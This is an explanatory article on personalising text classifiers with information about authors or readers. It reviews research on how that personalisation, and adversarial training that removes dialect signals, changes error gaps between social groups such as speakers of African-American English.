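# Personalising text classifiers to individual authors and its effect on differences between social groups

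## How a text classifier is fitted to a person

A text classifier attaches a label to a piece of writing. Examples include spam filters and software that sorts product reviews into positive and negative or picks out abusive comments for a moderator. Most classifiers use only the words. A personalised classifier also uses information about a person, either the one who wrote the text or the one whose reaction to it matters, so it can give the same words different labels for different people.

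How people write and what offends them vary with age, dialect, ethnicity and other traits they share with a social group. Fitting a classifier to individuals therefore changes how well it works for groups. It sometimes corrects mistakes that mostly affected one group and sometimes makes them worse. Researchers disagree about whether to use information about the person, ignore it and hold everyone to one standard, or use it only when every group gains.

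The remark "your English is very good" is a compliment when a language teacher says it to a student. It may well be an insult when a white man says it to a colleague who isn't white, since it suggests he did not expect her to speak the language. *COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared two models trained to explain why a statement might offend. One received only the statement, and the other also received a short description of the speaker, the listener and the situation. On remarks like this one, chosen because their meaning reverses with the setting, accuracy was 29% lower without the description. The figure therefore applies to hard cases, not everyday conversation.

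Jurgens, Seth and colleagues (2023), in *Your spouse needs professional help*, had annotators judge messages within 49 kinds of relationship, then trained a classifier on the judgements. Applied to a large body of everyday conversations, the classifier labelled about 19% of the acceptable messages as potentially unacceptable in some other relationship. For example, best friends can call each other dumb, but most other people can't. Whether rude words are toxic depends even more on who says them. Radfar, Shivaram and Culotta (2020), in *Characterizing Variation in Toxic Language by Social Context*, collected Twitter replies containing at least one of 56 such words and had students label 6,774 of them. The students labelled 28% of replies between people who followed each other as toxic, compared with 75% between people with no connection. *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025) similarly found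 that young readers were less likely to judge a remark toxic when it came from a friend than when it came from a stranger.

A generic model treats a text the same way whoever wrote or reads it, so it has to give the remark about English a single label, which will be wrong for either the teacher or the man at work. A personalised model can label the remark correctly for both, because its output also depends on a profile, meaning any information the model receives about a person.

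### Author and reader

The word "personalised" covers two tasks that people often confuse. In the first, the model interprets what a person's own text means. The profile describes the author, and the model estimates p(label | author, text), the probability of a label for this text from this author. In the second, the model predicts how a particular person would judge someone else's text. That person is the reader (or annotator, when their judgement serves as training data), and the model estimates p(label | reader, text). Both formulas simplify ones from *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2022), a study of moral verdicts on Reddit.

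The man's profile is useful for predicting whether he meant to be kind to his colleague at work, which is an author question. Predicting whether she would report the remark is a reader question, so her profile is the useful one. If he meant it kindly but she felt insulted, "friendly" and "insulting" are both correct labels, each for its own task. Flek (2020), in *Returning the N to NLP*, made the same point about sarcasm. One should ask the author whether a statement was meant sarcastically, but ask other people whether it came across that way, and specify which people were asked.

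The two answers differ considerably in practice. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 American social media users to provide 729 of their own posts and label the emotions in each. Six strangers per post then tried to identify those emotions, as did five language models of the GPT-4o generation. Agreement with the authors' labels, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. Strangers who shared the author's age group, gender and race did better than those who didn't. Telling the language models the author's demographics helped slightly. A classifier trained on strangers' labels therefore predicts how unspecified readers interpret a post, even if it is sold as a detector of what authors feel.

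Benchmarks also mix the two kinds of task. LaMP, a standard set of tests for personalised language models, includes both. *PROPER* (2025) describes LaMP's product-rating task as predicting a user's star rating from the review they wrote, which is an author task. *PRISP* (2026) describes the movie-tagging task as predicting the tag a user would assign to a film from its description, which is a reader task. A method's average score over LaMP is therefore weak evidence of how well it does on either kind.

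The distinction also affects who is harmed by mistakes. Errors in an author model affect people whose harmless comments are removed because of the way they write, while errors in a reader model affect people whose sense of an insult it fails to predict. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, point out that the usual practice of choosing each label by majority vote can obscure minority views before training begins.

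### What goes into a profile

Early experiments personalised classifiers using a few traits such as age and gender, which the person stated or a program guessed from their writing. A classifier can also use an identifier, which is only a code for the person, and learn during training which labels tend to go with it. Past texts give the model more information because they show how the person uses words. A social graph records who follows, answers or befriends whom. With large language models, the profile is often plain text in the prompt, the written input to the model, and may contain a description of the user or old messages retrieved by a search program. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now also have memory that lasts from one session to the next, as *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. In the experiment behind *Tailored to you* (2026), the prompt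 included either a summary of past conversations or the user's survey answers, with an instruction to tailor replies accordingly and not to mention having the information.

However the profile is supplied, the model has to combine it with the text. In one common design for readers, set out by Xu and Jurgens, one part of the model turns the text into a list of numbers *h*, another turns the person into a list of numbers *e*, and a learned function of *h* and *e* gives a probability for each label. Training adjusts these parts so that the probabilities better match the labels the person chose. Much of the model can be shared between users. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts from a user's past inputs and labels, and fitted only eight numbers to each new user. It scored better on all six LaMP tasks they tried than an earlier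 method that fitted 4.19 million numbers per user.

Some models adapt to a group and others to an individual. The survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) places the two on a scale that runs from a single user, through personas, to preferences that everyone shares. A group-level model makes one adjustment for, say, everybody over 45, so it needs only one fact about a new user, but it ignores differences within the group. A classifier that has learned to treat the remark about English as an insult from white speakers will be right about the man at work but wrong about white language teachers. Xu and Jurgens call this the ecological fallacy, the error of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average. An individual-level model needs the user's own record, which takes time to build up and may be inconsistent. The same survey cites a finding that annotators answer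 inconsistently about a quarter of the time, and a profile can't predict answers that vary at random.

In *Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models*, Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) tested group and individual information on five tasks, using models of the GPT-2 and BERT generation, which are now small and old. No approach was best overall. Estimating someone's age or openness from many posts worked best with both kinds of information together. For labelling single texts, the individual-level model did best, and adding group information made it worse. However, the individual-level model's lead over a model with no personal information was so small that it could be due to chance.

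### F1 and the error gap

Accuracy, the share of texts that get the right label, is a poor guide when one label is rare. If 5 comments in 100 are abusive, a program that never flags anything is 95% accurate. Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that deserved the flag) with recall (the share of deserving items that got one):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

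In the study by Radfar and colleagues, a simple statistical classifier that used only the words of a tweet reached a precision of 0.733, a recall of 0.696 and an F1 of 0.714. Adding the follower relationship between the two people raised precision to 0.765, recall to 0.759 and F1 to 0.762. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. When Jurgens and colleagues ran the Perspective API, a generic toxicity detector, on their relationship data, its precision was 0.422 but it found under a tenth of the inappropriate messages, so its F1 was only 0.157. Their best relationship-aware model had an F1 of 0.698. Many papers multiply F1 by 100, and many report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, which gives a rare label as much weight as a common one.

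The error gap is the difference in a model's error between two social groups, and measuring it requires scoring each group separately, which none of the figures above does. When Soni and colleagues used a model with no personal information to sort customer reviews by topic, it scored an F1 of 69.8 on reviews by people under 35 and 65.4 on reviews by people over 45, a gap of a little over 4 points. For more than two groups, they average the differences over every pair and call the result mean error disparity. On the age-estimation task, adding group information to an individual-level model cut this disparity from 0.215 to 0.181, and the estimates improved in all five age bands. But a gap can also shrink while results get worse, or grow while they improve.

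### Amplification and masking

Suppose a service has 1,000 equally active users, 900 in group A and 100 in group B. The table uses invented numbers to show the error of a generic model and two possible outcomes of personalising it.

| | Error for A | Error for B | Error overall | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic model | 10% | 20% | 11% | 10 points |
| Personalised, outcome 1 | 6% | 22% | 7.6% | 16 points |
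| Personalised, outcome 2 | 5% | 18% | 6.3% | 13 points |

A group's gain from personalisation is its error under the generic model minus its error under the personalised one. In outcome 1, group A gains 4 points and group B loses 2, so the error gap widens from 10 points to 16, which is amplification. The overall error still falls by nearly a third, from 11% to 7.6% (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 22), so anyone who looks only at the average will conclude that the new model is better and miss group B's loss, which is masking. With A's error at 6%, B's could rise to 56% before the overall error returned to 11%.

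In outcome 2 the gap also grows, to 13 points, but B's error drops from 20% to 18%, so neither group is worse off. Someone who cares chiefly about equality between groups can still object, while someone who cares about how well B's members fare would accept the change. The ratio of the groups' errors doesn't distinguish the outcomes either, since B's error is 3.7 times A's in outcome 1 and 3.6 times in outcome 2, compared with twice under the generic model. Only the gains for each group show that outcome 1 harms B and outcome 2 doesn't, which is why some researchers base their formal conditions on those gains.

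Podcast recommendation provides a real example of this pattern, though it is not text classification and the group that lost out was new users, not a social group. *A Unified Language Model for Large Scale Search, Recommendation, and Reasoning* (2026) reports that, relative to the older system, a language model raised the rate at which the right episode appeared in its top ten suggestions by 57% for people with a listening history but lowered it by 48% for simulated users without one. Such users made up about 2% of the data, so their loss would barely lower an overall score.

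Amplification can also take a form that the error gap misses. Suppose 10 in every 100 comments are insulting in both group A and group B. With group membership in the profile, the model misses 4 of A's insults and wrongly flags 2 harmless comments. For B, it misses 1 insult and wrongly flags 5 harmless comments. The model makes 6 errors per 100 comments in each group, so the error gap is zero. But it flags 8 of A's comments and 14 of B's, which makes B's members seem much ruder than A's although both groups write insults at the same rate.

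### New users

A cold start occurs when a model has little or no profile of a new user. Sui and colleagues measured its effect on a news-classification task. Their generic model had a macro-F1 of 0.536. The personalised model reached 0.560 with one past record per user and 0.621 with the full history, so most of the benefit came only with a longer record. The earlier method that fits millions of numbers per user scored 0.536 with one record, no better than the generic model. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) observes that methods that fetch old messages have the same limit, because there may be too little to fetch.

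A user can also be new to the model but have plenty of past writing, and the model's performance can then depend heavily on how it uses that writing. Plepi and colleagues tested this with people who were absent from the training data. One method, priming, puts a random sample of a person's comments in front of the text to be judged. Its macro-F1 fell from 80.6 to 41.2, and its accuracy was 70.2%. About 70% of the verdicts in that test carried the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have almost the same scores. Another method averaged numerical summaries of each person's comments, and its macro-F1 barely changed, from 83.3 to 83.2.

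Cold start also makes it possible for personalisation to mask a bias in the base model, which even group-by-group figures can miss. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) lists among the known biases of toxicity detection that harmless African-American English is too often labelled "toxic". Suppose a base model has that fault and is combined with a profile of an author's past comments. After enough comments, the model has learned that this author uses a certain word in a friendly way, and the false alarms stop. The profiles compensate for the fault one person at a time, but the base model still misclassifies the dialect.

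Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model misclassifies 10% of A's comments and 20% of B's without a profile, and 8% of both groups' comments with a full profile. A test on established users would show no gap in error rates. If one user in twenty is new, a test on all users would show error rates of 8.1% for A and 8.6% for B, a gap of half a percentage point, while the gap among new users would still be 10 points. The same 10-point gap applies to people who clear their history, open a second account or decline to share their data. Developers can detect this problem by running the personalised model with every profile empty and reporting the errors by group.

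## The case for taking the author into account

Supporters of using author information argue that a generic model fits some authors better than others. It learns what words mean from its training texts, and some kinds of people wrote far more of those texts than others did. Where groups use words differently, the model learns the usage of those who wrote more. Flek traces the habit of ignoring authors to the 1990s, when researchers began to build language tools from frequent patterns in large collections of text. They typically released one model per language, which suited "standard English" and an anonymous user. Flek argues that ignoring the differences between users kept researchers from noticing that these tools worked better for some people than for others.

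If that is right, a person who writes like the training data already gets something close to a personalised classifier, and a profile gives everyone else the same benefit. Hovy (2015), in *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance*, explains that researchers could overlook the problem for so long because they mostly trained and tested their models on news reports, whose language was fairly uniform and whose writers had similar backgrounds. Social media posts come from a much wider range of people, and most readers have some idea who is likely to write "super cute" and who is likely to write "rather satisfying". *Large Human Language Models* (2023) argues that, for newer models too, text alone is not enough to learn a language from.

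Flek also argues that users may want personalisation. Almost everyone expects a phone search for a pizzeria to return different results in different cities. Similarly, someone whose sarcasm most annotators miss may prefer a classifier that recognises it over one that agrees with the annotators.

### How a generic model's errors vary by author

An early sign of the problem came from part-of-speech tagging, in which a program labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. *Human Centered NLP with User-Factor Adaptation* (Lynn, Son and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2015 paper by Hovy and Anders Søgaard whose title is its result, *Tagging Performance Correlates with Author Age*.

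Yang and Eisenstein (2015), in *Overcoming Language Variation in Sentiment Analysis with Social Attention*, tested whether errors also cluster among people with social ties. They labelled tweets with a simple program that counts positive and negative words, then checked its results for pairs of authors connected on Twitter. The program was right about both authors or wrong about both more often than for pairs in networks with randomly shuffled links. Its mistakes therefore depended partly on the author's social circle, even though it had no information about the authors.

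Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020) made the most detailed of these measurements in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech*. They combined existing collections of tweets in five languages that annotators had labelled as hate speech or not. They used a face-analysis program to estimate each author's age, gender and race from the profile photo, and took the author's country from the profile location. They avoided estimating traits from the tweets because the wording would then have influenced both the grouping and the classifier's errors. In a small check, the program matched human judgements of the photos on age for 83% of users, race for 88% and gender for 94%.

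The researchers then trained four classifiers on the text alone. To measure unfairness, they added up how far each group's error rate lay from the overall rate. With two groups, the overall rate lies between their rates, so this sum is the difference between the two. The table shows the differences for the most accurate English classifier, which labelled 89.8% of tweets correctly. A false positive is a harmless tweet that the classifier flagged, and a false negative is a hateful one that it missed.

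| Groups compared | Difference in false positive rate | Difference in false negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 29 or under / older | 11.8 points | 4.1 points |
| Women / men | 5.5 points | 1.3 points |
| In the US / elsewhere | 6.1 points | 2.4 points |
| White / not white | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |

A difference of almost 12 points between age groups is large for a classifier that is wrong about only one tweet in ten. The measure gives only the size of the difference, so it doesn't show whether younger or older people had more harmless tweets flagged. Some differences in other languages were larger, but the Polish ones are based on tweets by just 86 users.

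A small difference between groups doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier works well. The false positive rates of one of the four English classifiers, based on the language model BERT, differed by only 1.2 points between age groups. But that classifier was barely better than chance at ranking hateful tweets above harmless ones, and a classifier that makes mistakes almost at random will make them about equally often for every group.

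The models date from 2020, and the labels are also flawed. Huang and colleagues note that annotators are more likely to mark tweets containing African-American English as hate speech. If so, some of the classifier's "correct" answers are wrong. They also did not test a classifier that had information about the author. Their results support Flek's diagnosis, but the remedy needs separate evidence.

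### Three ways to add author traits

The simplest remedy is to train a separate model for each group. Hovy did this with Danish, French, German, UK and US reviews from Trustpilot, a website where customers rate companies. The method uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that a program learns for each word so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Hovy trained one set of embeddings on women's reviews, one on men's and one on an equal mix, with the same amount of text for each. A word could therefore have different numbers in the women's and men's sets.

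To classify a piece of a review, Hovy's program looked up the embeddings of its words and summarised them in 500 numbers, such as the average and extremes of each embedding dimension. A simple statistical classifier then used those numbers to assign a label. Each review went to a classifier trained only on reviews by authors of the same gender. For comparison, Hovy also trained a single classifier on reviews by both women and men and used it for everyone.

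The separate classifiers raised average F1 across the five countries by less than half a point on each task. It rose from 61.92 to 62.16 for sentiment (whether a review was positive, neutral or negative), from 55.95 to 56.43 for the type of business, and from 59.15 to 59.53 for predicting the author's age group. F1 improved in 12 of the 15 combinations of country and task, and five of those improvements were statistically significant.

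Separate models require clear-cut groups. Lynn and colleagues object that people don't fall into bins, and that a boundary at a particular age may not match any real change in language. Their method uses numbers on a continuous scale instead. Suppose *x* is the list of features that a classifier extracts from a text, such as which words it contains, and *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are scores for the author, such as age or extraversion. The personalised classifier receives the original features plus a copy multiplied by each score:

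(*x*, *f*₁*x*, *f*₂*x*, …, *f*ₙ*x*)

Lynn and colleagues found that younger Twitter users tended to mean "thanks" sarcastically and older users tended to mean it sincerely. Let *x* be 1 if a tweet contains "thanks" and 0 if it doesn't, and let *f* be the author's age, scaled from 0 for the youngest user to 1 for the oldest. Suppose that training a sarcasm detector produces a weight of 1.2 for *x* and −2.4 for *fx* (these numbers are invented). If nothing else in the tweet affects the score, the score is 1.2*x* − 2.4*fx*, and the standard formula 1/(1 + e^−score) turns it into a probability of sarcasm.

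For a young author with *f* = 0.1, the score is 1.2 − 0.24 = 0.96, which gives a 72% probability of sarcasm. For an older author with *f* = 0.9, the score is 1.2 − 2.16 = −0.96, which gives 28%. An author in the middle of the scale gets 50%. When the tweet doesn't contain "thanks", both features are zero and the author's age makes no difference. A generic model has only one weight for the word, so if its training data contain equal numbers of young and old authors, the sarcastic and sincere uses roughly cancel out and "thanks" provides almost no information.

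Lynn and colleagues tried this on five tasks. One was phrase attachment, which means working out which word a phrase belongs to. In "I saw the man with a telescope", for example, "with a telescope" could describe the man or the seeing. Another was stance detection, which means deciding whether a text is for or against something. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and F1 for the others, all out of 100.

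| Task | No author information | With age | With gender | Best author scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| Phrase attachment | 71.0 | 70.8 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Sentiment | 60.6 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 61.6 |
| Sarcasm | 73.9 | 74.8 | 75.1 | 77.3 |
| Stance | 64.9 | 64.9 | 65.1 | 67.9 |

The best gains on phrase attachment, sarcasm and stance were statistically significant. The gain on sentiment wasn't, and random numbers used in place of the author scores were enough to raise the sentiment result to 61.1. Except in tagging, the author scores that worked best were those a program computed by looking for patterns that distinguish one person's writing from another's in up to 200 of each person's past tweets, rather than the scores for age or gender. The age and gender scores were also estimated from those tweets. The experiment is therefore better evidence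 for using an author's writing habits than for using demographic categories. It left out anyone with fewer than 20 past tweets.

Yang and Eisenstein found a way to personalise without past texts or demographic traits. Their model contains several classifiers and mixes their answers in proportions that depend on the author's position in a social network:

p(label | text, author) = Σₖ (weight of classifier *k* for this author) × p(label | text, classifier *k*)

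A program turns each author's position in the network into a list of numbers, so that people with similar connections get similar lists. The model then uses that list to compute a weight for each classifier. During early training, each classifier learns mostly from authors in one part of the network, so it picks up how words are used there. Because the weights depend only on position, the model can personalise for authors who have no labelled texts.

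The word "sick", for example, is usually negative but is praise in some circles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one classifier gives "that was sick" an 80% chance of being positive and another gives it 10%. An author whose connections produce weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73%. Another author, whose connections produce weights of 0.2 and 0.8, gets 24%. Combining classifiers this way raised the average F1 on three sets of test tweets from 68.43 to 71.24. On product reviews, using a network of which reviewers trusted each other, it rose from 78.43 to 80.19. The scores in all three papers pool authors from different groups, so they don't show whether any gap in error rates between groups narrowed.

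### Interpreting words or predicting opinions

Author information can help a classifier in two ways. It can change how the model interprets a word, such as "sick", or it can indicate which label the person's texts tend to get, regardless of wording. The case for personalisation is mainly about interpretation. Yang and Eisenstein explicitly separate the two by assuming that connected people use words in similar ways, not that they hold the same opinions.

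Their control experiments suggest that both effects occur. In one, they replaced each author's network position with random numbers, which contain no social information and only identify the author. The random numbers made no real difference on Twitter, where most authors in the data had written a single message. On product reviews, where the average author had written almost 11, they raised F1 from 78.43 to 79.43. More than half of the gain on reviews could therefore come from learning individual habits, such as one person's tendency to give related products similar ratings.

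Lynn and colleagues ran a comparable check with personality scores. They either multiplied the text features by the scores, as above, or added the scores as extra features, which shifts the prediction for a person without changing the effect of any word. For sarcasm, both versions raised F1 from 73.9 to 75.6, so the classifier apparently gained by learning who tends to be sarcastic. For stance, adding the scores raised F1 from 64.9 to 65.5, and multiplying raised it to 66.3. A third version, which only distinguished users above and below the average on each trait and learned separate word weights for them, raised it to 67.7. Interpreting words differently depending on the author therefore seems to have mattered more for stance than for sarcasm.

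The clearest recent evidence comes from *Towards Author-informed NLP* (Pendzel and Minkov, 2025), which again concerns stance detection. Pendzel and Minkov combined the tweet to be classified with the user's past tweets and a description of the user based on the popular accounts they follow. One of their examples, "I so love Biden", could be sincere or sarcastic, and the author's other interests are a reasonable clue. The full profile raised macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, on all five topics, including from 0.63 to 0.73 for tweets about Hillary Clinton and from 0.63 to 0.75 for tweets about Bernie Sanders.

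However, the classifier often scored at least as well without the tweet. On tweets about Joe Biden, it scored 0.72 with the text alone, 0.78 with the text and the full profile, and 0.80 with only the followed accounts. On feminism, the three figures were 0.55, 0.66 and 0.68. The feminism test contained only about 50 tweets, so small differences there mean little, but when a model does better without the text, the improvement can't come from interpreting the text better. A model trained on opinions about feminism and applied to opinions about Clinton scored 0.70 with followed accounts alone and 0.57 when the tweets were added.

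Pendzel and Minkov also found that users' stances often correlate with their gender, age, ethnicity, education, income and politics, which the accounts they follow partly reveal. They warn that a classifier given this information about the author may reinforce social biases. For example, it may commit the ecological fallacy by labelling an ambiguous tweet with the opinion common among people like its author. They used BERT, an older model, because newer and larger ones may have been trained on the test tweets. Their results therefore don't show how much a current model would gain from information about the author.

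Flek acknowledges the danger, and notes that stereotypes can do harm even when they are accurate on average. Flek proposes more detailed personalisation. Someone may use emotional language with friends but not at work, so a model should have several profiles of each person and choose one to suit the setting. That would reduce the reliance on group stereotypes, but it would also require much more data about each user.

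### Whether the gains come from demographics

Even when author information helps a classifier interpret words, demographic traits may not be the reason. In Hovy's Trustpilot data, women and men reviewed different things, with pets the most common category for women and computers for men. In *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?*, Hung, Lauscher and colleagues (2023) used a newer kind of model on the same reviews to test other explanations for the gains.

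They started from a version of BERT trained on 104 languages and trained it further on the reviews. The model had to fill in hidden words and predict the author's gender or age group, which was meant to teach it how each group writes. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same reviews without the author labels. They tested how well each version classified sentiment and topic, then repeated the experiment with models built for a single language. The table gives F1 averaged over the five countries.

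| Model and extra training | Sentiment, gender data | Topic, gender data | Sentiment, age data | Topic, age data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual, none | 67.0 | 61.4 | 60.2 | 58.0 |
| Multilingual, reviews only | 68.0 | 62.2 | 60.5 | 59.1 |
| Multilingual, reviews and author labels | 68.6 | 62.1 | 60.5 | 59.4 |
| Single-language, none | 68.5 | 62.8 | 61.2 | 59.9 |
| Single-language, reviews only | 68.7 | 63.0 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
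| Single-language, reviews and author labels | 69.2 | 63.2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |

Training with author labels seems to help the multilingual model. On sentiment in the gender data, for instance, it scored 1.6 points higher, but 1.0 of those points came from training on the reviews without information about their authors. The single-language models, which handled their languages better from the start, gained less. With the age data, adding author labels made them worse than training on the reviews alone.

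The results for separate groups are similar. On sentiment, the multilingual model without extra training had an F1 of 68.4 for women's reviews and 65.7 for men's, a gap of 2.7 points. Extra training with author labels raised the scores to 69.4 and 67.0. Extra training without the labels raised them to 69.3 and 67.0, so the gap shrank about as much when the model learned nothing about gender.

Hung and colleagues also replaced the reviews in the extra training with blogs and social media posts whose authors' age or gender was known. Average F1 on English-language reviews was then 0.4 to 1.0 points lower than with training on reviews. If the model had been learning mainly how men and women write, the source of the text should have mattered less. They conclude that demographic knowledge had a negligible effect, although they report that gender-based training generally helped somewhat and age-based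 training did not.

This result weakens Hovy's case without refuting it. Hovy trained both the separate and the mixed models on equal amounts of review text, so familiarity with reviews can't explain the difference between them. Subject matter might explain it, at least for sentiment, because Hovy balanced the proportions of positive and negative reviews but not the types of business. The women's classifier may have been better partly because it was trained on more reviews of pet shops. If so, it would make more sense to personalise by interest, as *User Factor Adaptation for User Embedding via Multitask Learning* (2021) does, than by gender.

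Hung and colleagues also tested something slightly different from personalisation. Their models labelled the mixed set of reviews from the text alone, without any information about who wrote each one. The experiment shows that a competent language model gains little from general knowledge of how groups write, but it leaves open whether the model would gain from knowing that a particular author is 19. Soni and colleagues did give their models such information, but for labelling single texts the benefit was small enough to be due to chance.

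Supporters can reply that an average over all texts is the wrong test, because most reviews are equally clear whoever wrote them. If the meaning depends on the author in 2% of texts, using the profile perfectly can raise accuracy by at most 2 points, and those texts may come mostly from people for whom the generic model already works badly. This is fair, but it implies that researchers should measure the gain on ambiguous texts and for each group, which the early papers did not do. Some newer designs concentrate on unclear cases. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026), for example, describes a model of readers that learns demographic corrections mainly where the text alone is weak evidence.

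### Tasks that may not need the author

Flek concedes that no one has identified tasks that should not be personalised, partly because researchers tend to report personalisation only when it works. Published gains are therefore likely to be larger than a developer would get from the same methods on a new task. Flek suggests legal text as one such task, because its meaning should not depend on who is involved, though some readers might still want a simplified version.

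Part-of-speech tagging may benefit little from information about the author. Lynn and colleagues tried 12 ways of adding such information to a tagger, of which ten lowered its accuracy and only one raised it. They suggest that the neighbouring words usually determine a word's part of speech, whoever is writing. For example, "run" is a noun in "a long run" and a verb in "they run". Yet Hovy and Søgaard found that tagging accuracy varied with the author's age. A generic model can therefore be less accurate for one age group even if adding author information doesn't fix the problem. Training it on more text by that group might help more than telling it each author's age.

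## The case for one standard that ignores who is speaking

Other researchers agree that classifiers treat some authors unfairly but propose the opposite remedy. Dialect and style hold clues to who wrote a text, so a classifier trained on text alone still responds to the author. These researchers want the classifier to learn to disregard those clues. The result would be a blind classifier, a generic model that applies one standard to everybody.

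### False alarms on African-American English

Much of this work concerns African-American English, a dialect used by many African Americans and some other people. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that annotators had marked as hate speech, offensive or neither. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a program that had learned which words are associated with which ethnic groups by matching 60 million tweets to census data for the places where the tweets came from.

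Among tweets that the annotators had not marked as offensive, the classifier called 46.3% of those in African-American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English typical of white users. A second classifier, trained on about 100,000 tweets, wrongly called 26.0% of the first group and 4.5% of the second abusive. Sap and colleagues also ran the first classifier on tweets by people who had stated their race, and it was 1.5 times as likely to call a tweet offensive if the author was African American.

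The problem did not show in the first classifier's accuracy. It correctly labelled 94.3% of tweets in African-American English and only 87.5% of the others. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, later noted that annotators had marked 97% of the African-American English tweets in that collection as toxic, so a program could score very well on them by flagging nearly all of them.

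Both classifiers were generic models that received only the text. The Perspective API also received only the text, and it gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", an equally harmless sentence in African-American English, a score of 95%. Withholding an author's profile evidently doesn't stop the author's dialect from affecting the score.

The bias also appears in systems newer than these classifiers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a language model's possible replies during training. On average, the reward models were 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on African-American texts, and they often scored those texts lower than equivalents in mainstream white English.

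### Training a classifier to ignore dialect

Xia and colleagues tried to remove the dialect signal with adversarial training. An encoder *H* turns a text *x* into a list of numbers. A classifier *C* uses those numbers to predict the label *y*, abusive or not, and an adversary *D* uses them to predict *z*, which is 1 if the text is in African-American English and 0 if it isn't. The encoder is trained to keep the adversary from predicting the dialect. A loss *L* measures how far each prediction is from its target.

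Training starts in the ordinary way, by adjusting the encoder and the classifier to predict the labels:

minimise over *C* and *H*: the sum of *L*(*C*(*H*(*x*)), *y*)

After this stage the encoder's numbers contain whatever helps to predict the label, including the dialect. The adversary then learns to read the dialect from them:

minimise over *D*: the average of *L*(*D*(*H*(*x*)), *z*)

Finally, the encoder and classifier train again with a new goal, while the adversary stays fixed:

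minimise over *C* and *H*: the average of α × *L*(*C*(*H*(*x*)), *y*) + (1 − α) × *L*(*D*(*H*(*x*)), 0.5)

The last two stages alternate, so the adversary keeps learning to detect traces of dialect that the encoder has failed to remove. The target of 0.5 trains the encoder to reduce the adversary's accuracy to chance. If the adversary were always wrong instead, anyone could recover the dialect by reversing its answers.

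Xia and colleagues set α, which balances the two aims, to 0.05, putting nearly all the weight on hiding the dialect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that with one encoder the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90% and the adversary identifies the dialect with 90% confidence, while with another encoder these figures are 70% and 50%. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for such models, the classifier's loss is 0.105 with the first encoder and 0.357 with the second, and the adversary's term is 1.204 with the first and 0.693 with the second. The totals are 0.05 × 0.105 + 0.95 × 1.204 = 1.15 and 0.05 × 0.357 + 0.95 × 0.693 = 0.68. Training minimises this total, so it favours the second encoder, even though the classifier is worse at recognising abuse with it.

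Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *The Authors Matter*, applied the same idea to individual words in a method called Debiased-TC. In one example, a sentiment classifier labelled "Yup, I goin to be a great guest!" as negative but correctly classified a nearly identical sentence with "Yes, I going". "Yup" and "goin" give information about the author but not about the mood. Debiased-TC adds a layer that gives every word a weight before the text reaches the classifier. An adversary is trained to predict the author's group from the same weighted words. Its training signal reaches the weighting layer with the sign reversed, which lowers the weights of words that help to predict the group, while words that help to predict the label gain weight.

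### What removal gained and what it cost

Xia and colleagues trained their models on the same two collections as Sap and colleagues. They also tested the models on 20,000 separate tweets in African-American English, all of which they assumed to be harmless. The false positives in the table are tweets in that dialect that the model wrongly classified as abusive or offensive.

| | Larger collection, ordinary training | Larger collection, adversarial training | Smaller collection, ordinary training | Smaller collection, adversarial training |
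|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, same collection | 20.94% | 17.69% | 38.27% | 42.59% |
| False positives, separate tweets | 16.44% | 14.29% | 23.68% | 24.34% |
| Accuracy | 81.18% | 80.27% | 91.90% | 90.68% |
| Macro-F1 | 66.15 | 66.80 | 75.15 | 76.05 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about one point for both models and slightly raised macro-F1. It reduced false alarms for the model trained on the larger collection but increased them for the model trained on the smaller one. Xia and colleagues attribute the increase to the test set, which had only 49 harmless tweets in African-American English, so a rise of 4 points amounts to about two tweets. But false alarms also rose slightly on the 20,000 separate tweets, where sample size can't explain the rise. The labelling is a likelier reason, because if annotators label 97% of the tweets in a dialect toxic, a model has almost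 no examples from which to learn that the dialect itself isn't toxic.

Training never fully removed dialect information from the encoder's output either. The adversary's accuracy fell by 2 to 10 points, depending on the dataset, and the classifier's accuracy collapsed after six to eight passes through the data. Xia and colleagues report false positive rates only for African-American English, so their results don't show whether the gap between dialects narrowed.

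Liu and colleagues measured gaps between groups using deliberately skewed training sets, in which one group of authors wrote four positive examples for every negative one and the other group wrote the reverse. A model trained on this data tends to learn a shortcut from the author's style to the label. In their sentiment test, Debiased-TC cut the difference in false positive rates between Black and white authors from 23.6 to 6.1 points and the difference in false negative rates from 41.5 to 4.6 points. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.6%, presumably because the shortcut had been causing errors.

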